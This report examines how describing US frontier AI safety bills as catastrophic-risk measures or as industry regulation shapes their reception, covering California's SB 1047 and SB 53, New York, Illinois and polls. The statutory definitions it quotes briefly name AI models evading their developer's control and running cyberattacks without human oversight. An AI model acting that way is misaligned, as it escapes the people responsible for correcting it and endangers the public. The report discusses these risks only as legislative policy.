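# Catastrophic-risk regulation or industry regulation: how the framing of AI safety bills affects their political reception

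## What are the two ways of describing an AI safety bill?

A frontier AI safety bill would place duties on the companies that train the most capable AI models. Three American states have enacted one: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature amended in 2026, and Illinois in July 2026. A federal counterpart, the FRONTIER Act, reached Congress in July 2026. Supporters often describe such a bill as protection against catastrophe, for example a biological attack planned with a model's help. Others, and sometimes the same supporters, describe it as government rules for AI companies. Evidence has to settle whether describing the same legal text differently changes how legislators and voters receive it, and the answer depends first on what these bills contain.

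### What the bills require

California's law, SB 53, is the template. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers any "frontier developer", meaning a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, and the count includes any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year.

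A large frontier developer must publish and comply with a safety plan (a "frontier AI framework" in the statute). The plan covers ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does in that case, and how it protects unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) from theft. The company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Employees who work on these risks are protected from retaliation when they report a danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

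These are mostly disclosure requirements. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), calls the bill a "very light-touch approach" and notes that it sets no particular standard for what a company discloses.

The other two states kept the structure and changed details. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident under both the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither California nor New York has that requirement, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. New York also has no whistleblower provisions.

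Some bills go well beyond disclosure. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines would have been up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for repeat offences. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the summary on BillTrack50, a legislative tracking site. It would also displace state laws on the same subjects. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's "large" tier requires $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending, and its "very large" tier requires $5 billion and $10 billion respectively.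 "AI safety bill" can therefore refer to a duty to publish a document or a power to halt a product, and people answering a survey that uses only that phrase have to guess which is meant.

### Catastrophe in the statute, and extinction

California, New York and Illinois all define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes falls in a company's share value and harm from information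 that was already publicly accessible.

The definition covers some events that the word "catastrophe" may not suggest, such as an unsupervised cyberattack that destroys $1.1 billion of property but injures nobody. It also excludes some widespread harms. If a chatbot harmed a thousand people in separate conversations, the definition would not apply, because no single incident meets the threshold.

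The word "extinction" does not appear in SB 53, although the legislature's findings mention loss of control. Yet to explain to legislators why loss of control deserved attention, the committee staff cited the statement by several hundred AI experts and executives that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. The bill's clause on evading control makes this connection easy to draw. A model that evaded control and ended humanity would meet the statutory test, but so would one that evaded control and seriously injured 51 people. Focusing on extinction lets supporters present the bill as more urgent, but it also makes the bill easier for opponents to attack, since readers who think extinction far-fetched may then dismiss a rule about cyberattacks too. Even careful summaries can misstate what the bill covers. The staff's opening synopsis gives the threshold as more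 than 50 deaths, omitting serious injuries.

### Frames

The standard definition of framing in political communication comes from Robert Entman, who wrote in 1993 that to frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more prominent, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) adds that a frame can change who appears to have a stake in an issue, or the expertise to decide it. For example, security specialists may seem the natural witnesses at a hearing on a bill presented as being about bioweapons, whereas the chamber of commerce may seem the natural witness if the same bill is presented as being about compliance costs.

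Researchers distinguish two kinds of framing. In equivalence framing, the wording changes but the facts stay the same. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration in 1981, when they asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When one programme was described as certain to "save" 200 people, 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. When it was described as one under which 400 people would "die", only 22 per cent did. An AI bill can be reworded in the same way, so that a duty that "applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million" becomes one that "exempts every company with revenue of $500 million or less".

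Emphasis framing stresses different considerations about the same measure. Describing an AI safety bill in terms of catastrophe or industry is framing of this kind, since bioweapons and compliance costs bring up different facts, both of which may be true. A drop in support after people hear what a bill costs may therefore reflect new information, whereas reversing an answer because "save" became "die" is inconsistent.

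In the catastrophic-risk frame, the problem is what AI models could do, and the remedy is to take precautions before the harm occurs. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, used this frame in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, where she spoke of safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

The industry-regulation frame has three versions, and one Illinois law has attracted all of them. The accountability version treats powerful companies as the problem and disclosure and penalties as the remedy, as in the headline of JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The burden version treats the rules themselves as the problem. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at the firm Skadden, comes close to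 this version when it warns of a growing "patchwork" of state laws. The capture version holds that the regulated companies have shaped the rules to suit themselves, a suspicion with a long history in economics. A sentence in CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* supports that reading, reporting that lawmakers were following the New York and California model "at the urging of industry lobbyists".

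The bill is a remedy in the catastrophe and accountability descriptions and part of the problem in the burden and capture descriptions. The capture description does not always lead to a vote against the bill, because a legislator who believes that companies wrote it may want either to kill it or to toughen it.

Supporters and opponents of AI safety bills each use both frames. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, promised in a single sentence to "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" and to give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). His Republican colleague Scott Franklin anticipated the burden objection, saying the bill would spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape". In their letter on SB 53, the California Chamber of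 Commerce and two technology trade groups used the burden frame when they complained of a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". But they also argued that the bill neglected catastrophic risk, because a small company could build a dangerous model and fall below the revenue threshold.

### One clause in four descriptions

Suppose a bill has one clause, which requires developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents to the state. As in the enacted laws, the plan must address catastrophic risks. Each sentence in the middle column is a true description of that clause.

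| Frame | Description of the clause | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | The companies building the most powerful AI would have to explain how they guard against disasters such as an AI-assisted biological attack, and alert the state when something goes badly wrong. | Each company writes its own plan, and the clause sets no minimum standard. The state gains no power to stop a release. |
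| Accountability | AI companies with more than half a billion dollars in revenue could no longer keep their safety plans and serious incidents to themselves. | The kind of harm at issue. Many of these companies publish such plans already, and the clause offers injured people no compensation. |
| Burden | The state would impose new paperwork and reporting duties on companies developing a young technology. | The purpose of the paperwork, and the thresholds that exempt start-ups. |
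| Capture | The state would write into law a practice that leading AI developers already follow, using plans they draft themselves. | The duty falls on large developers alone, so it adds no cost for smaller rivals. A company can drop a voluntary practice but could not lawfully drop this one. |

The claim in the capture row is well supported. California's legislature stated in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted such plans voluntarily. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the same point in its letter backing the bill but drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that without a legal duty, competition could tempt companies to cut back on their safety and disclosure programmes.

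People fill the gaps in a description with guesses. Someone who reads only the catastrophe sentence may imagine inspectors who can halt a dangerous model, while someone who reads only the burden sentence may imagine a three-person start-up filling in forms. If they then disagree about the clause, it may be because they guessed differently about what the bill does.

A false description differs from a frame, although the two often appear together. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reviewed opponents' claims about SB 1047 and judged several of them wrong on the text. One was that start-ups and academics would have to comply, when the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train or $10 million to fine-tune. The claim that the bill's shutdown rule would kill open-source AI was harder to classify. The rule was meant for models under a developer's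 control, but one phrase in the June 2024 version lacked that qualification, and legislators added it only in the final amendments. Whether a description is slanted but true or simply wrong can therefore depend on which draft the speaker had read.

### Why the effect of words is hard to isolate

Legislators usually change more than the vocabulary between bills, so if one bill fails amid talk of burdens and a later one passes amid talk of transparency, the new vocabulary may not explain the different outcome.

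New York changed the wording and the substance of its RAISE Act in the same amendment. The version that Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compared with California's law used "critical harm" as its key term, with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The amended act uses "catastrophic risk", a more alarming term, and a threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed the group of developers with the heaviest duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. If companies objected less afterwards, the record would not show whether they were responding to the new wording or to the lower penalty.

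SB 53 changed in a similar way while it was still a bill. Late amendments renamed its "safety and security protocols" with a milder phrase, "frontier AI frameworks". They also removed independent audits, cut the maximum penalty by 90% and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

Endorsers also change, partly because the text of a bill changes. Many people judge a bill by who supports it, so Anthropic's support for SB 53 may have swayed legislators who never noticed how anyone described the bill. A description can also change the text. Brookings judged that the false claim that developers would have to prove their models safe probably helped to remove the "reasonable assurance" standard from SB 1047. Such a description affects a bill's reception both directly and by changing the text, and only the direct effect is framing in the strict sense. Outside events also affect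 reception. President Trump had recently floated a federal executive order on AI when the Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026.

More data of the same kind does not solve this problem. Schiff compared about 4.9 million public Twitter messages on AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 from members of Congress, and used time-series models to test whether the public's frames predicted the politicians'. Even though he knew the order of events, he warned that his methods could only "nod towards causation".

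A clean test would show everyone the same clause on the same dates, with the same thresholds, penalties, sponsor, party, and list of supporters and opponents. Researchers would randomly assign which description each person read. The descriptions would all be true and similar in length, and would give a similar number of reasons, so that none was better argued than the others. Afterwards, the researchers would ask people what they thought the bill did, to identify anyone who had inferred a tougher or weaker law from its description. One group would read the clause with no description, because otherwise the researchers could not tell whether a difference in support between two descriptions came from one raising it or the other lowering it.

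## Why was California's SB 1047 vetoed and SB 53 signed?

California came closer than most states to testing how framing affects an AI safety bill's reception, though no legislature has run a true test. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote two bills covering the developers of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The legal duties, the bills' backers and the way officials talked about the bills all changed a great deal between the two.

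### What SB 1047 would have required

Besides the shutdown rule, the version of SB 1047 that reached Newsom contained several other duties, listed in *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024). Before releasing a "covered model", one above the bill's computing and cost thresholds, developers would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty event or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They would also have had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and hire an outside auditor every year. Firms that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

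The bill also required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid causing or enabling a critical harm. The attorney general could sue for damages or a court order, and could seek civil penalties in narrower circumstances, such as when people or property had actually been harmed. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, under which people must pay for harm that sensible precautions would have prevented. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, argue that AI developers already owed this duty under the common law, but concede that the bill would have widened the state's authority.

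Earlier drafts of SB 1047 were stricter. According to the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the June 2024 version would have required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, created a state Frontier Model Division and, from 2028, barred developers from releasing a covered model without a certificate from an accredited auditor. Later amendments dropped the planned division, replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care, removed criminal penalties for perjury and restricted the state's power to act before harm occurred. Kohler and Klaus think the first drafts helped make the bill a target for criticism because their perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language alarmed open-source developers.

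### How each side described it

In his official statement to the Assembly committee in June 2024, Wiener referred to "responsible, appropriate guardrails" and to lessons from technologies that had grown unchecked. He also said the bill would promote the industry's growth through CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups and researchers. He did not mention weapons, casualties or catastrophe. The bill's full title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. In August, with the bill under attack, Wiener shifted to presenting it as a way to hold the industry accountable, telling KQED that the labs would only have to do the safety testing they had "repeatedly and publicly committed to perform".

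Other people raised the risk of extinction. The committee's staff began their analysis with an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". The staff called SB 1047 a strong framework for oversight given that risk, and quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. The Center's lobbying arm was one of the bill's three sponsors. Yet the staff also called the requirements "not onerous" and pointed out that the bill would apply only to models trained with roughly ten times the computing power used for any model that existed at the time.

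News reports described the risks SB 1047 addressed in different terms. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) referred to protocols for preventing catastrophes, whereas Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, wrote that the bill aimed to limit "the most existential threats". An earlier article in Fortune (2024) gave risks to critical infrastructure and the creation of nuclear weapons as examples of existential threats, though these would be catastrophic without necessarily ending humanity.

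Opponents mostly described SB 1047 as a burden on industry. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, objected that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk uses and punished developers for misuse by other people. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken American leadership. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, also argued that it would entrench the largest developers. Supporters and opponents each published polls in which their own description of the bill did well.

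Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that risks such as chemical and biological weapons were a national security matter for the federal government, and so used the catastrophic-risk framing as an argument against state regulation. KQED listed Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, among the bill's supporters. Anthropic gave what Kohler calls "measured support" after some of its suggested amendments were adopted, and warned of a potential for serious misuse within one to three years. Researchers were also divided. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, backed the bill, while the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said it would "stifle innovation".

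The committee's June 2024 list shows 19 organisations opposed to the bill and two more opposed unless the author amended it. The 19 include trade bodies for land-title companies and fuel retailers. Those businesses do not train frontier models, so their trade bodies were probably following the Chamber of Commerce's lead rather than weighing the bill's description of AI risk.

### How elected officials read it

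The California Legislature passed both bills. SB 1047 was the tougher one, and its supporters talked about extinction, yet the Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1, before most of the concessions to industry. The bill later cleared the Assembly Appropriations Committee along party lines, according to KQED, and both chambers then passed the final text. According to the Legislature's bill analysis, SB 53 passed the Senate Judiciary Committee 13–0, Senate Appropriations 6–0 and the full Senate 37–0, with all ten Republicans voting yes. The analysis gives the Assembly vote as 45–7, before the roll call was available. The explanation for the different outcomes therefore lies with the governor and the people who were pressing him.

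Many of those people were Democrats in Congress. Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Most of her letter, however, dealt with the legal text. Lofgren said that developers had no standard tests to confirm that a model might cause a critical harm. She also argued that companies liable for other people's misuse would stop releasing open models, that entrepreneurs would not build on a model its developer could switch off, and that some firms might leave California.

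Lofgren's objection about hypothetical risks used the word "existential," which did not fit the bill's definition of critical harm. In the June draft, that definition began at mass casualties or, for some kinds of incident, $500 million in damage. But Lofgren also doubted the catastrophic risks, writing that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. The models the bill would cover were still hypothetical, since by the committee's account nobody had yet trained one large enough.

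In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), sent four days later, Wiener wrote that the bill was about new pathogens and cyberattacks that could shut down the power grid or the banks, harms he called "catastrophic (though not necessarily existential)". He complained that opponents liked to dismiss the bill's supporters as "doomers" worried about *Terminator* scenarios, which he said were "not the focus of this legislation". In response to the criticism that the bill neglected present-day harms, he explained that California legislators usually take up bills one at a time, and he listed nine others on deepfakes, discrimination and similar problems. The Nation (2024) disputed critics' claim that companies would have to adhere to federal guidance that did not yet exist, since the bill called only for them to consider such guidance.

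On 19 August, after further amendments, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another House Democrat from Silicon Valley, wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). They thanked Wiener for "great improvements" but still asked the legislature to reject the bill. Their argument no longer included the word "existential", but they now objected that the bill put "speculative misuse" ahead of misuse that people could already observe, such as scams. They also argued that controls on the physical materials for weapons would do more good, and that Congress should handle the subject. Wiener's distinction between catastrophe and extinction may have changed their vocabulary. Their continued opposition is weak evidence about framing in general, because both had already opposed the bill in public and would have found it awkward to reverse.

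Lofgren's letter also gave other people a reason to oppose the bill. CalChamber (2024), the Chamber of Commerce's news service, cited it two days later under a headline about a "Leading Calif. Democrat". Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful" (Silicon Republic, *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill*, 2024). The copy of her statement on Longterm Wiki cites Lofgren's concerns and Lofgren's rank on the committee in support. The letter worked as a cue because a legislator who trusted Lofgren on technology could take a position without studying the shutdown clause. Pelosi had to deny a report that she opposed the bill because Wiener might run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat.

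Eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren and Eshoo, wrote to Newsom on 15 August about their concerns with SB 1047. Ro Khanna, another of the eight, said the bill would punish individual entrepreneurs and small businesses, in a statement reprinted in Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*. Newsom could therefore veto the bill with prominent fellow Democrats on his side.

### What the veto message objected to

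In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before protecting the public, and he disagreed with anyone who saw no problem to solve. He also wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress failed to act.

Newsom objected to SB 1047's design and to the evidence behind it. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for applying strict standards to large models even when they did trivial tasks, regardless of whether they were deployed in high-risk settings or given sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

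On the last point, Newsom came closer to Lofgren's position. He contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. He accepted preventing catastrophe as a reason to legislate but was not persuaded that anyone yet knew which models might cause one. Early in his veto message, he also reminded senators that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation.

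His complaint about size is hard to reconcile with that warning. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a better bill would cover more companies, including the small ones that opponents wanted to protect. A veto message also contains only the reasons a governor is willing to publish. Brice describes an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry, and nobody outside Newsom's office can say how much it influenced the veto.

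### How SB 53 was different

After the veto, Newsom chose three experts to lead a working group on frontier models: Li, the bill's best-known academic critic; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Their final report, published in June 2025, gave Newsom the evidence he had asked for. According to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the group analysed the capabilities and risks of frontier models and made recommendations on transparency, its limits where security is at stake, and how much to regulate.

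Wiener built SB 53 on that report. The bill dropped SB 1047's duty of reasonable care and shutdown requirement, and relied mainly on disclosure. Amendments then weakened it further. Besides the late cuts to audits, fines and scope, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists smaller concessions: contractors lost whistleblower protection, the attorney general lost the power to adjust which developers the law covers, and companies were allowed to withhold their assessments of models used internally from the public.

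Anthropic supported SB 53, and Li, Cuéllar and Chayes said it moved California towards the "trust but verify" principles of their report. In October 2024, Kohler and Klaus had used the same phrase about SB 1047, urging legislators to preserve that approach. Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter of SB 1047 who writes the newsletter thezvi, had summarized most of its safeguards as having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. That summary also fits SB 53. Supporters could have presented SB 1047 as a transparency measure too, if they had left some of its provisions out of the description.

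The governor's language changed between the two bills. He used "catastrophe" or "catastrophic" three times when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) uses neither word. It refers to "critical safety incidents", public safety, cybersecurity and national security, and to balancing safety with innovation. The press release does not mention catastrophe either. It describes the published safety plan as an account of how a company has incorporated national and international standards and industry best practice, although the plan must also address catastrophic risk.

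| Element | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Text: liability | Duty of reasonable care to avoid critical harm; the attorney general could sue for damages | No duty of care; large developers must follow the plan they publish, and no developer may mislead the public about catastrophic risk |
| Text: audits | Outside audit every year | None; large developers describe how they use third parties to assess risk |
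| Text: shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | None |
| Text: penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Text: scope | Models above a computing threshold that cost over $100 million to train | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million |
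| Text: term for the harm | "Critical harm" | "Catastrophic risk" |
| Description: title | Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act |
| Description: Wiener | Guardrails, growth of the industry, promises the labs had already made | "Commonsense guardrails", innovation, trust and accountability |
| Description: Newsom | Catastrophe is a real concern, but the bill picks the wrong models on too little evidence | Innovation, public trust, safety and national security |
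| Description: Li | Would "stifle innovation" | Moves towards transparency and "trust but verify" |

### Softer text, different words or changed politics?

SB 53's milder terms explain much of the difference in outcome. For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047 allowed a first fine of up to $10 million, ten times SB 53's maximum for a violation. That $1 million maximum is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which SB 53 counts a developer as large. Business opposition also fell. The 2024 list of SB 1047's opponents had 21 organisations, while the committee's analysis of SB 53 names two outright opponents and three groups that wanted amendments. The three groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had opposed SB 1047 outright. The committee's staff warned that some groups had not had time to respond to the latest concessions,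 so the count of five may overstate the opposition.

SB 53 did not fix the flaw Newsom had put first. It still selects models by the computing power used to train them, without considering where they are deployed, although it adds a revenue test that spares smaller companies most of the duties. It partly answers his call for adaptability by requiring the state's technology department to recommend updates every year, but SB 1047 also provided for revising its thresholds. A more plausible explanation is that a crude threshold matters less when crossing it means publishing documents than when it means audits and lawsuits. This would mean Newsom was more troubled by how burdensome the duties were than by the choice of models, although his message focused on the models.

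The case that framing was a separate cause is weaker. SB 53 made catastrophe more prominent than SB 1047 had. SB 1047's operative term was "critical harm", while SB 53's is "catastrophic risk", and the amendments that softened SB 53 also merged its separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that term. If the idea of catastrophe had caused the veto of SB 1047, Newsom should have found SB 53 harder to sign.

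Wiener did not change his description much either. He was already promising guardrails and innovation in 2024, and in an interview about both bills, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, he told Zeff that the conversation about AI was "in some ways, existential". In a more recent letter released by his office, he and legislators from New York and Illinois warned of models "going rogue". The clearest change in vocabulary was in Newsom's messages. Because a governor writes a signing message after deciding to sign, Newsom's words in September 2025 are better evidence of how he wanted the public to see the law than of what had persuaded him.

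The politics had also changed by the time SB 53 reached Newsom. When he vetoed SB 1047, Lofgren said that Congress and the administration were both "moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and that September Newsom's office justified SB 53 partly by citing the federal government's failure to act. Two of the three organisations that had sponsored SB 1047 also sponsored SB 53, but the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, which had been the sponsor most closely tied to warnings of extinction. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 was based on a report by Newsom's own experts.

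The effects of these political changes are hard to separate from those of the changes in the text. In 2024 Li had objected to the shutdown requirement and to its effect on open-source developers and academics. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, so her support for the principles behind it can be explained without a change of framing. Lighter duties and a process that Newsom controlled explain most of the difference in outcome. It can't be attributed entirely to either one, because Newsom never had to decide on SB 53's text without the report or on SB 1047's text with it.

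Framing may still have mattered indirectly. Lofgren called the risks hypothetical and existential, which let fellow Democrats oppose a safety bill while saying they favoured safety, and their opposition made a veto politically easier. But she also attacked the liability and shutdown provisions in the same letter, and she kept opposing the bill after Wiener had rejected the existential reading. She would probably have opposed SB 1047 even if it had been described more mildly, though perhaps fewer colleagues would have joined her.

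## How much did question wording change the polls on SB 1047?

Pollsters asked about SB 1047 in at least eight surveys between May and September 2024 and found support ranging from 28 to 78 per cent. The lowest and highest figures come from surveys in which voters heard only one side's description of the bill. When voters heard arguments from both sides, between 59 and 70 per cent supported it. These differences may not be due to framing alone, because nobody assigned the descriptions at random and some of them were wrong.

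### What each side told voters

The highest figure for support comes from a survey that Economic Security Project Action, one of SB 1047's three sponsors, commissioned while the bill was on Newsom's desk. YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) found that 78 per cent of 1,136 registered voters supported the bill, 12 per cent opposed it and 10 per cent were not sure. The sample was national, not limited to California. Respondents were told that companies developing the most powerful AI systems would have to test them before release. If the tests showed that a system could cause "catastrophic harm to society", for example by shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add reasonable safeguards or the attorney general could hold it accountable.

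The next question asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill. The published results show only those two answers, with 80 per cent for signing and 20 per cent for rejecting. The sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, put the 80 per cent figure in the headline of its press release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). Support was two points higher than in the previous question and opposition was eight points higher, so most of the undecided respondents seem to have chosen rejection once they had to pick a side.

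This description was one-sided but mostly accurate. It didn't mention the annual audits, the shutdown requirement or cost. It also overstated the power the bill would have given the state, because amendments in August had sharply narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before a critical harm was imminent, as Brookings explained.

Support was lowest in the California Chamber of Commerce's survey of 1,005 likely California voters. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reports that 28 per cent supported SB 1047, 46 per cent opposed it and 26 per cent were neutral. Rosenblatt's firm, Bold Decision, told respondents that the bill would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and that small start-ups could be fined tens of millions of dollars for not implementing "orders from state bureaucrats". It added that some people thought such burdensome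 rules would drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. It gave no argument for the bill and did not mention any danger the bill was meant to prevent. Just before reading this description, respondents had read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years.

Some of that description had a basis in the bill's text. SB 1047 still included a Frontier Model Division when Bold Decision held its interviews on 9–12 August. Wiener removed it on 15 August, according to Bustamante (2024), in *[US] California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*. But the division's job was to oversee compliance, and each developer would have designed its own safety plan. The fines could have reached tens of millions of dollars, but only for developers of models far too expensive for a small start-up to train, so the claim about start-ups was the most misleading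 part of the question.

A spokeswoman for the Chamber told The American Prospect that the question came directly from language in the bill. Wiener called it a push-poll question, meaning one written to turn people against something, and said it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill was surprised that such a question produced only 46 per cent opposition.

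### Polls that gave both sides' arguments

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, polled on the bill repeatedly. In its 9 July survey of 1,000 Californians, 59 per cent supported the bill, 20 per cent opposed it and 22 per cent were not sure (*SB 1047 Survey*, 2024). Respondents first read that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable if they had not taken appropriate precautions and their models caused "catastrophic harm". They then read supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, followed by opponents' claims that supporters were fearmongering and that the bill would create red tape, push companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest.

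Although the poll included arguments from both sides, its summary of the bill already used the catastrophic-risk frame, which gave that frame an advantage. The summary also omitted the new state agency, which the Chamber had put first in its own description. When AIPI asked about eight of the bill's provisions separately, the agency was the least popular, with 53 per cent support, compared with 74 per cent for safety measures.

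Opinions in the July survey were also weakly held. Only 47 per cent of respondents wanted their state legislators to vote for the bill, 12 points fewer than had just said they supported it, and 38 per cent were not sure. Forty-seven per cent said a legislator's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their own vote. A governor could therefore have believed the supporters' polls and still concluded that a veto would do him little political harm.

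AIPI's *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047* found that support had risen to 65 per cent by early August. Opposition had also risen, from 20 to 25 per cent, so the bill's lead had barely changed and there were mainly just fewer undecided people. The American Prospect reported that another AIPI survey later that month found 70 per cent support.

After critics complained about these surveys, AIPI's director wrote a new one with Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who was sceptical of AI regulation. Their survey of 1,018 likely California voters, conducted on 13–14 September, found 62 per cent in favour and 25 per cent opposed (AIPI, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*). The description avoided the word "catastrophic". It listed safety protocols, audits, certification of compliance, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney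 general, all of which were in the final bill. Opponents' arguments came first this time, and the warning about red tape and lost jobs was replaced by one that the bill could concentrate power within the AI industry by harming open-source AI. This is close to the capture version of the industry-regulation frame. Supporters again warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Academics with no stake in the bill also polled on it that month. USC's *State poll* (2024), run jointly with two California State University pollsters and Cal Poly Pomona, found 56.9 per cent in favour and 14.7 per cent opposed. The university's press release describes the bill simply as requiring developers of advanced AI models to adopt safety measures.

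| Sponsor | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Description of the bill | Support | Oppose | Undecided or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | Safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm; arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | Safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm, as summarised in the release | 65% | 25% | about 10% |
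| California Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | New agency, fines on start-ups, companies leaving | 28% | 46% | 26% |
| Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered US voters | Tests and safeguards against catastrophic harm | 78% | 12% | 10% |
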